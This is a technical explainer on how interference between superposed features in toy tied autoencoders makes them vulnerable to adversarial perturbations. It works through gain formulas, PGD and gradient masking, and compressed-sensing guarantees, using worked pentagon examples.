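# Adversarial perturbations that exploit interference between superposed features in toy models

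## Superposition, interference and adversarial perturbations in a small network

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers. An image classifier, for instance, converts the pixels of a photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, its last hidden layer, and computes a score for each possible label from that list. Properties of the input, such as a curve or a dog's ear, often correspond to directions in the space of the hidden layer. The more strongly a property is present, the further the hidden layer's values move along its direction. Researchers call these properties features. In superposition, a network stores more features than the hidden layer has dimensions. Their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a change in one feature also changes the values that the network computes for others, an effect called interference.

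An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause a large error in the output. Such changes can be invisible to a person and still make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. There are several competing explanations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, proposed another, interference between features. On this account, if many features leak slightly into one output, an attacker can change all of them slightly at once. The conditions for this are common. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions.

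Nobody has a full list of the features in a large network, and even the word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions and don't commit to any of them. A toy model avoids these problems because the experimenter creates the features and can read each feature's direction from the weights.

### The tied autoencoder

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is trained to compress n numbers, called features, into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover the originals. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The feature density, 1 − S, is the probability that a feature is active.

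The squeeze is a multiplication by a table of weights W with m rows and n columns: h = Wx. Column i of the table, written w_i, is the direction that stores feature i. To recover the features, the network multiplies h by the same weights transposed, which is why the autoencoder is "tied". It then adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. This last operation is the ReLU, and the whole network is

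x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b).

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average value of the squared error, the sum of (x_i − x'_i)² over all features. The original study also weighted features by importance. Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied attacks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and gave every feature the same weight.

Five features in two dimensions are enough to see the network at work. When the data are sparse, the best arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found points the five columns at the corners of a regular pentagon. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the exact weights for the limiting case in which one feature is active at a time: every column has length 1.170 and every bias is −0.282. Suppose feature 1 has the value 0.6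 and the others are zero. If w_1 points along the first axis, the hidden layer is (0.70, 0). The rest is arithmetic:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W^T W x | 0.82 | 0.25 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.25 |
| After adding the bias | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.03 |
| Output x' | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1 on the pentagon, and they receive positive interference of 0.25. The bias pushes this just below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Features 3 and 4 lie on the far side, receive negative interference, and would come out as zero even without a bias. The bias also makes the output for feature 1 slightly too low. Once feature 1 rises above about two thirds, the bias no longer cancels the interference on its neighbours, and at full strength each of them comes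 out at 0.14 although neither is present.

### Why sparse data favour overlapping directions

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks which, for equally important features, splits the loss into two sums:

Σ_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)².

Storing another feature lowers the first sum. Once m features fill the m dimensions, it also raises the second, by at least as much.

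The ReLU changes the balance, as an example with two features in one dimension shows. Let their weights be 1 and −1, with no bias. Features stored in exactly opposite directions like this are called an antipodal pair. If only one is active, the other receives negative interference, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. Errors arise only when both are active. The hidden layer then holds only the difference between them, and each output falls short by the smaller of the two values. The expected squared error is (1 − S)²/3. If the model instead gives the whole dimension to one feature and always guesses the average for the other, the expected squared error is (1 − S)/3 − (1 − S)²/4. The antipodal pair has the lower error whenever the feature density, 1 − S, is below 4/7. At a density of 0.1, its error is about a ninth of the alternative's. Elhage and colleagues compared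 these arrangements in theory and in trained networks, varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and found an abrupt switch between them.

The argument carries over to larger networks. The loss is a weighted sum over the number of features active at once, and as sparsity approaches 1, inputs with at most one active feature dominate it. When no features are active, only a positive bias adds to the loss. When one is active, negative interference adds no loss, and a negative bias can make small positive interference harmless too. Inputs with several active features can still produce large errors, as the pentagon shows. If features 1 and 3 are both 0.6, each suppresses the other below zero, while feature 2, which sits between them, receives positive interference from both. The output is 0.23 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present. However,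 at a feature density of 0.05, only 2.3 per cent of five-feature inputs have two or more active features, so these errors do little to steer training away from the arrangement.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how far the best weights reduce the error below that of a network whose output is always zero. They studied a close relative of the model that has no bias, takes inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. With a purely linear network, or with features at right angles, the reduction is at most of the order of p·m, where p is the feature density. With overlapping features and the cube, it grows to the order of p·m³, provided the data are sparse enough (p below roughly 1/m³) and there are more than m³ features to store. The theorem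 does not cover the ReLU, but it confirms for a similar model that the advantage of overlap comes from sparsity and a nonlinear output together.

All of this assumes that features occur independently. When features tend to occur together, interference from one can reinforce the correct value of another. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) documents this effect in similar autoencoders.

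The bias removes interference that stays below a threshold, and on sparse data the total interference usually does. Gorton and Lewis argue that this leaves the network vulnerable, because an attacker who activates many interfering features together can push the total above any threshold the network would learn from ordinary inputs.

### Measuring overlap

The product W^T W contains everything the network needs to know about the arrangement of its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, call it the interference matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product w_i · w_j. Entries on the diagonal are squared lengths, and entries off the diagonal measure interference. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i, the number that the network computes for it, is

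|w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j.

In the pentagon, every row of the matrix contains 1.37 once, 0.42 twice and −1.11 twice. In a network without superposition, the row for a stored feature has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Experiments also need a single measure of superposition, usually features per dimension, which is the sum of all squared weights (the squared Frobenius norm of W) divided by m. The sum of squared weights equals the sum of the squared column lengths, so it counts the stored features if their columns have length close to 1 and the other columns have length close to 0. For example, if five features in two dimensions have the columns (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), the squared lengths add up to 4, the number of stored features, and dividing by 2 gives two features per dimension. Any value above 1 indicates superposition. Elhage and colleagues plot the reciprocal,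 dimensions per feature. Gorton and Lewis print the formula with n, their number of features, in the denominator, but the quantity they describe requires the number of hidden units.

The count depends on the assumption about column lengths. Bereska and colleagues warn that multiplying all weights by a constant changes the result even though the arrangement stays the same. The pentagon, for example, stores 2.5 features per dimension, but the formula gives 3.42 because its columns are longer than 1. A separate check of each column's length shows which features the network has stored. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), which also uses 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, treats any feature with a column shorter than 0.01 as dropped.

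An average over the whole network hides differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also define the dimensionality of a single feature, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to unit length. The denominator projects every column, including w_i, onto the direction of feature i and adds up the squares, so it grows with the number of features that share the direction. A feature at right angles to all others has D_i = 1. Each member of an antipodal pair with unit lengths has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5, whatever the common length of the columns. Both the five corners of the pentagon and the two antipodal pairs in the earlier example add up to 2, the number of hidden dimensions. The total can never exceed that number, according to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022),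 which studies the same quantity under the name "capacity". Any dimensionality that one feature gains in a full network, others must lose.

### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

Comparing attacks requires a definition of a small perturbation. The attack budget, epsilon, is the largest perturbation allowed, measured in a chosen norm. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input. Changing 100 inputs by 0.01 each gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in L2 and 0.01 in L-infinity. An L2 budget of 0.1 would also allow a change of 0.1 to one input and none to the other 99, so an attacker with an L2 budget has to choose how to divide it among the inputs. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every input by the full amount. Elhage and colleagues attacked the tied autoencoder with an L2 budget of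 one tenth of the average length of an input vector, as did Gorton and Lewis.

The definition of a successful attack depends on the task. For a classifier, Stevinson and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input within the budget that changes the predicted class or, in a targeted attack, produces a class the attacker chose. An autoencoder has no classes, so the attacker tries to increase the reconstruction error or shift one chosen output.

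The standard way to search for such inputs is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. It runs as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how the error responds to a slight change in each input, and take a small step that increases the error. With an L-infinity budget, every input moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
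3. If the step has left the budget, return to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then start again from other points and keep the most damaging result.

Stevinson and colleagues, for example, take 50 steps of a quarter of the budget each, from five starting points.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the evidence that it comes close is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. In the tied autoencoder, PGD can fail because the gradient vanishes. When all five inputs to the pentagon are zero, every readout is −0.28 after the bias, so the ReLU returns zero and a slight change to any input leaves the output unchanged. The gradient of the output is therefore zero and gives PGD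 no direction to follow, although a larger step could increase the error. This problem is known as gradient masking. Elhage and colleagues encountered it on very sparse data and calculated their attacks directly from the interference matrix instead. Gorton and Lewis added a little noise to the input before taking a single gradient step.

The first question is how the strength of an attack grows as a network stores more features per dimension. Strength can mean the gain (the change in a readout per unit of budget) or the damage to the whole output. The second is whether the perturbations found by an optimiser such as PGD point in the directions predicted from the interference matrix. Stevinson and colleagues tested the second question on a small classifier that must identify the class with the most evidence.

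## How many small input changes add up in one readout

To show how superposition helps an attacker, Elhage and colleagues compare one row of the interference matrix in two networks. In a network without superposition, the row for feature 1 is

(1, 0, 0, 0, ...).

In a network with superposition, it looks more like

(1, e, −e, e, ...),

where e is a small number. Without superposition, only feature 1 can move readout 1. With superposition, an attacker can raise the features with positive entries and lower those with negative entries, so that all their effects on readout 1 have the same sign. Suppose there are 100 features and e is 0.2. Changing each of the other 99 inputs by 0.01 then moves readout 1 by about 0.2, as much as a change of 0.2 in feature 1 itself.

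More training data would not remove these entries. Elhage and colleagues note that even a network fitted to unlimited sparse data would keep them.

Before the work on superposition, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that any model that sums many inputs is vulnerable to this attack, because each input can change imperceptibly while the sum changes a lot. In their account, the model uses the weights in the sum for its task. In the tied autoencoder, however, feature 1 is the only useful input to readout 1, and every other entry in the row is a by-product of squeezing the features together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They change the output but do nothing to lower the loss. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention, as a hypothesis, that interference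 weights are one cause of adversarial examples.

The formulas below follow from the definitions of the model and the budget, and each holds only under the assumptions stated with it.

### The best perturbation against one readout

Write g_i for row i of the interference matrix and δ for the perturbation. Before the bias and the ReLU, readout i changes by

g_i · δ = Σ_j (w_i · w_j) δ_j.

The original input does not appear in this expression, so the same perturbation works equally well on every input until the ReLU comes into play. A dot product equals the product of the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For a perturbation of fixed L2 length ε, it is therefore largest when δ is parallel to the row:

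δ = ε g_i / |g_i|, which changes the readout by ε |g_i|.

The gain is the length of the row, the square root of Σ_j (w_i · w_j)². Elhage and colleagues used this formula to calculate one adversarial perturbation per feature, then kept the most harmful one. The same argument gives the best attack on a classifier when the difference between two class directions replaces w_i.

The attacker changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the target. An input with twice the overlap gets twice the change and contributes four times as much to the total change in the readout.

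The length of the row is closely related to D_i, the fraction of a dimension that feature i has to itself. If all columns have length 1, the denominator of D_i is the squared length of the row, so the gain is 1/√D_i. For other lengths, the gain is |w_i|²/√D_i, where |w_i|² is the effect of feature i on its own readout. In both cases, 1/√D_i is the ratio of what an attacker achieves by changing all the features to what they achieve by using the whole budget on feature i. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* also interprets D_i as the squared correlation between a feature and its readout. With D_i = 0.2, a fifth of the variation in the readout comes from the feature itself and the rest is interference. An attacker can therefore move a readout most, relative to the feature's own effect, when interference makes up the largest share of its variation.

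In a regular pentagon with columns of length 1, feature 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two far features. The squares of these overlaps add up to 2.5, so the gain is √2.5, or 1.58. With a budget of 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.063, 0.020, −0.051, −0.051, 0.020), which raises readout 1 by 0.158. Lowering the two far features accounts for 52 per cent of this increase, raising feature 1 for 40 per cent and raising the neighbours for 8 per cent.

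Part of that increase is expected, because the autoencoder is supposed to reproduce its input and readout 1 should rise when feature 1 does. A stricter measure counts only attacks that leave the target feature unchanged. Without superposition, the gain then drops from 1 to 0 because no other feature affects the readout, so by this measure the attack exists only because of superposition. In a network with superposition and columns of length 1, the gain is √(1/D_i − 1), which is 1.22 for the pentagon.

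### More features in the same space

The dimensionalities D_i add up to at most m, so their average over n stored features is at most m/n. If the columns have length 1, at least one feature must therefore have a gain of √(n/m) or more, however the directions are arranged. Rearranging them can shift this weakness to a different feature.

Every feature has a gain of exactly √(n/m) when the directions are evenly spread. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame: WW^T is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the columns cover all directions of the hidden space equally. For n columns of length 1, the multiple is n/m, and

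|g_i|² = w_i^T (WW^T) w_i = (n/m) |w_i|² = n/m.

The pentagon is a tight frame. So is a set of antipodal pairs, one along each axis.

Gorton and Lewis, like Olah and colleagues, used 100 features in 20 dimensions. At these sizes the gain is √5, or 2.24, and it falls to 2 if the attacker doesn't change the target feature. Random directions are slightly less evenly spread. The squared overlap between two of them averages 1/20, so the squared length of a row averages 1 + 99/20 = 5.95, and the typical gain is 2.44.

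Keeping individual overlaps small does not help against this attack. Olah and colleagues found that interference weights have an upper limit in toy models fully trained on very sparse data. But when the directions are evenly spread, the squared entries of each row add up to n/m, however that total is distributed. A network without a few large overlaps must therefore have more medium-sized ones.

### Damage to the whole output

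An attacker may want to spoil the whole reconstruction instead of one readout. Suppose every ReLU is open, so every readout is positive after the bias, both before and after the attack. The output then changes by W^T W δ. The gain is the greatest possible length of this change per unit of budget, which equals the largest eigenvalue of W^T W. If the columns of W have length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so the largest is at least n/m. In a tight frame it is exactly n/m, a value that *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) also uses. The gain is therefore 2.5 for the pentagon and 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Squared error grows with the square of the gain, which is 25 in the larger network.

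A network trained on sparse data will rarely reach n/m, because most of its ReLUs are closed. The pentagon cannot reach it at all. Its five directions cancel out, so its five readouts always add up to zero before the bias, and with a negative bias they cannot all be positive. For a tight frame with only some ReLUs open, the gain is

√((n/m) λ),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the part of the interference matrix that belongs to the open features. With one open ReLU, λ is 1 and the formula returns √(n/m). With all of them open, λ is n/m. Two neighbouring features of the pentagon give 1.81, between the two extremes of 1.58 and 2.5.

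Gorton and Lewis warn that Elhage and colleagues' attack maximizes the error in a single output and may be far from the best way to increase the total squared error. In a tight frame with every ReLU open, the attack does both, because the network stretches any perturbation parallel to a row by n/m, the largest factor possible. The warning matters for uneven arrangements and closed ReLUs. Anyone comparing a measured vulnerability curve with these formulas also has to check whether the curve plots one readout, the whole output or the squared error.

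### An equal change to every input

With an L-infinity budget, the attacker only has to choose the sign of each change. The best choice, the sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, raises each input whose entry in the row is positive and lowers each one whose entry is negative. The gain is the sum of the absolute entries, Σ_j |w_i · w_j|. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues prove the general rule for linear classifiers in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For a budget in the Lp norm, the gain of a linear readout is the Lq norm of its weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gain is therefore the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 budget and the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity budget.

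The pentagon has a gain of 1 + 0.618 + 1.618 = 3.24. For 100 random directions in 20 dimensions, the absolute overlap averages 0.18, so the gain is about 1 + 99 × 0.18, or 19. The absolute overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages roughly 0.8/√m, so the gain for n directions grows roughly as n/√m.

| Target of the attack | Budget | Scaling | Pentagon | 100 features in 20 dimensions | Assumptions |
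|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One readout | L2 | √(n/m) | 1.58 | 2.24 | Columns of length 1, evenly spread |
| Whole output | L2 | n/m | 2.5 (out of reach) | 5 | The same, with every ReLU open |
| One readout | L-infinity | roughly 0.8 n/√m | 3.24 (from its own row) | about 19 | Random directions of length 1 |

Most of the difference between 2.24 and 19 comes from the size of the budget. Changing each of 100 inputs by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length 10ε, and an L2 attacker with that budget would move the readout by more than 22ε. The better comparison is with a network without superposition, where one readout has a gain of 1 under either budget.

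The two budgets also have different effects as networks grow. If a network stores 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, still five per dimension, the L2 gain remains 2.24, but the L-infinity gain rises to about 57 if every feature overlaps with nearly every other. Elhage and colleagues often found features in small groups with no interference between groups. A network made of separate pentagons would have an L-infinity gain of 3.24 no matter how many pentagons it had.

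Godfrey and colleagues tested how the norm affects scaling in ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They let PGD change only a random subset of the pixel values and measured how often it succeeded. The success curves for different subsets nearly coincided once the budget was multiplied by the fraction of values that PGD could change for L-infinity, or by the square root of that fraction for L2. Both results match the rule for a linear readout, which supports the idea that small changes add up in large networks too. However, any roughly linear model would give the same results, whether or not its weights came from interference.

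### Ordinary interference and chosen interference

Ordinary inputs also cause interference, often from a few fully active features, whereas an attack changes each input by perhaps a hundredth. The attack can still have as large an effect because ordinary interference mostly cancels.

Suppose the directions are random. Each active feature adds a positive or negative amount to readout i, with no preference for either sign. The contributions then add up like the steps of a random walk, and their typical total is |x|/√m, where |x| is the L2 length of the input. An attacker with 10 per cent of that length shifts the readout by 0.1 |x| √(n/m). Dividing one by the other gives

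attack / typical interference = 0.1 √n.

The attack's strength relative to typical interference doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because adding dimensions weakens both by the same factor. It does grow with the number of features. The attack is half as strong as typical interference with 25 features, equally strong with 100, and ten times as strong with 10,000.

In the network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, a feature density of 0.05 makes five features active on average, with an average value of 0.5. A typical input then has a length of about 1.29, and its interference shifts a readout by about 0.29. The attacker's budget of 0.129, spread across 100 inputs, allows a typical change of about 0.013 to each. These changes also shift the readout by about 0.29, because they all push it in the same direction.

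Random noise of the same size moves a readout much less than an attack does. *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (2011) analyses noise that enters a signal before compression, which multiplies the noise's variance by the number of inputs per measurement. In superposition, random input noise likewise reaches each readout with n/m times the variance it would have without overlap. But most of the noise cancels, so a random perturbation of length ε typically moves a readout by ε/√m, only 1/√n of what the best attack achieves. With 100 features, the best attack moves the readout ten times as far as typical random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that training on random noise is an inefficient defence, because the expected dot product between the noise and any fixed direction is zero.

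### When the push opens a closed ReLU

The calculations for one readout stop just before the bias and the ReLU. If the readout of an absent feature lies at −t after the bias, the output remains zero until the attack raises it by t. The smallest L2 budget that opens the ReLU is

t / |g_i|.

In the trained pentagon, each row has length 1.170² × 1.58 = 2.16, and an empty input leaves every readout at −0.282. The attacker therefore needs a budget of at least 0.13 to produce any output.

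An ordinary input can bring a readout much closer to the threshold. In the earlier example, with feature 1 at 0.6 and the others absent, the readout of feature 2 was −0.03. Now let an attacker with 10 per cent of the input's length, 0.06, try to make feature 2 appear without changing the input for feature 2:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
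| Perturbation | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| Perturbed input | 0.615 | 0 | 0.015 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| W^T W x | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.63 | −0.75 | 0.17 |
| After adding the bias | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −1.03 | −0.11 |
| Output x' | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perturbation raises readout 2 by 0.10. The first 0.03 closes the gap left by the bias, and the remaining 0.07 appears in the output as a feature that is absent from the input.

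Most of this effect comes from features 4 and 5, which the attacker pushes below zero. No training input contains negative values, but the formula of Elhage and colleagues allows them. If the attacker must keep every input at zero or above, only features 1 and 3 remain useful. The same budget then raises readout 2 by 0.036, and the output is less than 0.01. With many random directions, the restriction weakens the attack less. About half of the overlaps have the right sign, so an attacker who can only raise inputs keeps about 70 per cent of the gain.

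For a rough estimate of what the bias can do in a larger network, suppose that ordinary interference among the 100 features in 20 dimensions is normally distributed and that the bias sets the threshold two standard deviations above zero. On a typical input with 95 absent features, ordinary interference alone opens about two of their ReLUs. The attack adds one standard deviation to whichever readout the attacker picks, so it can open the ReLU of any absent feature whose readout is already more than one standard deviation above zero. That gives the attacker about 13 more features to choose from, and only one is needed. With 10,000 features, the attack adds ten standard deviations and can open the ReLU of almost any absent feature.

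A more negative bias would block a given attack, but it would also remove weak features that are really present and lower the output for strong ones.

### Why good recovery on typical inputs is not enough

The toy network solves a version of the compressed sensing problem, which is to recover a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. Gorton and Lewis remark that compressed sensing theory guarantees reconstruction only with high probability and under random conditions, so it offers no protection against an adversary.

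*Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for recovering sparse signals. A non-uniform guarantee means that, for any given sparse signal, a randomly drawn measurement matrix will probably allow recovery. Each matrix may still fail on some signals, and these may differ from matrix to matrix. A uniform guarantee means that a single matrix works for all sparse signals. *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All* (2010) describes how an adversary who learns enough about the matrix can construct a signal whose measurements are all zero, which defeats an algorithm with only a non-uniform guarantee.

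Training gives the toy network something closer to the non-uniform kind because it minimizes the average loss over typical inputs, so inputs that almost never occur have little influence on the weights. The attacker chooses the input after the weights are fixed.

The attacker may not need to read the weights. The hidden layer of the tied autoencoder is a linear sketch, a short summary of a long list of numbers computed by multiplying the list by a matrix. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) studied sketches used to estimate the list's length as a vector. They proved that an adversary who sees the answers can find lists on which the estimate fails, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the sketch, however much computation goes into the answers. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) sharpens the result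 by showing that, for any linear sketch, a number of queries on the order of the sketch's dimension squared is enough. Estimating a length is a different task from reconstructing features, so these theorems do not directly bound attacks on the toy model. They show that a guarantee for inputs chosen in advance can fail once inputs depend on earlier answers.

The remark by Gorton and Lewis is too broad, because uniform guarantees do exist, though they cover fewer active features than some results that hold only for most sets of active features. *Two are better than one* (2011) explains that the uniform bounds rely on the largest overlap between any two directions. According to *Average Case Analysis*, when the largest overlap is of order 1/√m, recovery typically works for a number of active features proportional to m. Worst-case arguments based on the largest overlap guarantee recovery only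 for a number of order √m.

Suppose 100 features are represented by random directions in 20 dimensions. Switching on five randomly chosen features at full strength shifts another feature's readout by about 0.5, because their positive and negative overlaps with it partly cancel. Switching on the five features with the largest positive overlaps shifts it by about 2.2, even though the input is equally sparse.

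A small perturbation also takes the input outside the class of sparse signals, because it changes all 100 values. A useful guarantee would therefore have to cover inputs with a few large entries and many small ones. Ideally, the error in the reconstruction would be at most some constant C times the L2 length of the small entries. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents a theorem by Cohen and colleagues on the price of such a guarantee. If it is to hold for every input, the number of measurements must exceed

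(1 − √(1 − 1/C²)) × the number of inputs.

When C is close to 1, this requires nearly as many measurements as inputs, whatever method reconstructs the signal. With 20 dimensions and 100 features, C must be greater than 1.67.

A better decoder cannot solve the problem, as an example with an evenly spread network of 100 features and 20 dimensions shows. One feature starts at 1 and the others at 0, and each of the other 99 inputs is then changed by minus a quarter of its overlap with that feature. These changes are typically 0.05 in size, and their combined L2 length is 0.5. In the hidden layer, they add up to exactly the opposite of the feature's direction, which leaves the hidden layer at zero, the same as for an empty input. No decoder can tell the two inputs apart, so one that handles the empty input correctly must return zero here too. Its error is then 2.24 times as long as the perturbation,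 which is again a factor of √(n/m).

Erasing a feature in this way takes a perturbation of length 1/√(n/m − 1) for every unit of the feature's value. A perturbation limited to 10 per cent of that value would be enough only at 101 or more features per dimension. Below that density, a decoder more powerful than a single ReLU layer might still recover the feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that compressed sensing algorithms are, in principle, much more powerful than the toy model.

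## Attack strength as sparsity and features per dimension rise

The gain formulas describe a network with fixed weights. Testing whether attacks grow stronger as features crowd together requires networks with different numbers of features per dimension, but no setting of the tied autoencoder controls that number directly. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues varied it indirectly by training networks on increasingly sparse data, which made the networks store more features, and then attacked each one. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment in 2025 with a different attack. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension in both studies, but how steeply and smoothly it rises depends on the attack and the definition of vulnerability.

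### Why gradients fail on sparse inputs

Elhage and colleagues first generated their attacks with gradient descent, but gradient masking made this difficult on extremely sparse inputs, where the ReLUs are closed 99 per cent of the time.

The formula for the gradient shows why. Let e_i = x'_i − x_i be the error in output i, measured against the original input. The gradient of the total squared error with respect to the input is

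2 Σ e_i g_i, summed over the outputs whose ReLU is open,

where g_i is row i of the interference matrix. A closed ReLU contributes nothing to the sum. In a network with 400 features and 1 per cent of its ReLUs open, the gradient combines four rows and leaves out the other 396.

By the rough estimate for 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attacker can choose among about 13 absent features whose ReLUs are closed but could be opened within the budget. Their rows don't appear in the gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient will tend to miss them, and the network will look more robust than it is. But a zero gradient can also reflect real robustness. In the trained pentagon, an empty input produces no output until the budget reaches 0.13, so the network is robust to smaller perturbations of that input.

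The gradient can also vanish when every ReLU is open. On fully dense data the network behaves almost like a linear one, and the best linear network's errors are orthogonal to every change an attacker can make in its output, so the weighted rows cancel. A little noise is enough to start the attack, because every direction that reaches the hidden layer does the same damage. Noise helps less with closed ReLUs. With 100 features in 20 dimensions and S = 0.9, random noise as large as the attack budget, about 0.18, typically moves a readout by only 0.04, so it opens only ReLUs that were already close to opening.

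### The analytic attack and the noisy gradient step

The analytic attack of Elhage and colleagues tries every row of the interference matrix, scaled to the budget, and keeps the one that most harms the network's performance. Inactive ReLUs do not change these candidates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction as isolating a mechanism in known feature space. The attack requires knowing the features, and an attacker facing an ordinary network does not have the interference matrix.

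Gorton and Lewis used their noisy gradient step for the main results. It follows the gradient of the squared error and needs no list of features.

The pentagon shows how the two attacks differ. As before, feature 1 is 0.6, the other features are zero, and the budget is 0.06. Outputs 3 and 4 stay at zero throughout.

| Attack | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 5 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
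| None | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Row of feature 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Row of feature 2 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Row of feature 3 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.028 |
| One gradient step | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |

The attacks along the rows of features 4 and 5 mirror those along the rows of features 3 and 2, so the most harmful analytic attack is the one aimed at feature 3 or feature 4. It does not open its target's ReLU, whose input is much too far below the threshold, but it suppresses feature 1 as a side effect. The gradient step suppresses feature 1 more efficiently. Only the first ReLU is open, so the gradient is a multiple of row 1. Output 1 is already slightly too low, so the step that increases the error lowers it further. An analytic attack that also tried each row with its sign reversed would find the same perturbation. The gradient step could not have produced the false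 value of 0.10 in output 2, because that output's ReLU was closed when the attacker computed the gradient.

These differences can change which of two networks looks more vulnerable, because the analytic attack targets a single output and the gradient step targets the total squared error. Suppose attacks shift one output of network A by 0.3 and twenty outputs of network B by 0.1 each. Network A then has the larger single error, but network B has the larger total squared error, 0.20 against 0.09.

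The analytic attack also has only one candidate perturbation per feature, but the best perturbation may be a mixture of several rows. For example, when two neighbouring features of a pentagon with columns of length 1 are active and their ReLUs are open, a perturbation along either feature's row changes the two outputs by 1.65 per unit of budget, while a mixture of both rows changes them by 1.81.

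The attacks also weaken under different conditions. On dense inputs, many ReLUs are active, so the gradient combines many rows. On sparse inputs it combines few, while the analytic attack can still use all of them. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so each gives only a lower bound on vulnerability, and how far that bound falls below the true value can change with sparsity. Part of the difference between two published curves may therefore come from the attacks rather than the networks.

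### What the vulnerability ratio measures

Both studies divide each network's vulnerability by that of a network without superposition, so a reported value of 3 means three times as vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis use the network they trained at a feature density of 1.0, where every feature is present in every input, as this baseline.

The baseline network can still be attacked, because it stores one feature's worth of information per dimension and passes changes in that information directly to the output. If the attacker changes the input by ε in a direction the network stores, the output also changes by ε, and the squared error rises by ε². The ratio therefore compares interference with this direct effect. Both attacks should do about equally well on the baseline, since every stored direction is equally good, so it is a fair common starting point for the two curves.

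Elhage and colleagues observe that on dense data nothing ties the stored directions to individual features, so the network represents arbitrary mixtures of them. If 20 dimensions are spread evenly over 100 features in this way, the columns have length 0.45, and so does each row of the interference matrix. The gain of a single readout is then 0.45, whereas 20 dedicated features would each have a gain of 1. Yet both arrangements contain one feature per dimension. A score based on a single readout would therefore make the dense baseline depend on which arrangement training happened to produce, but the squared error over the whole output rises by ε² in either case.

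Dividing every value by the same baseline removes the units and any other factor that stays constant across the series, so results can be stated as ratios, such as "three times as vulnerable". It does not remove factors that change with sparsity, and it leaves correlation coefficients unchanged.

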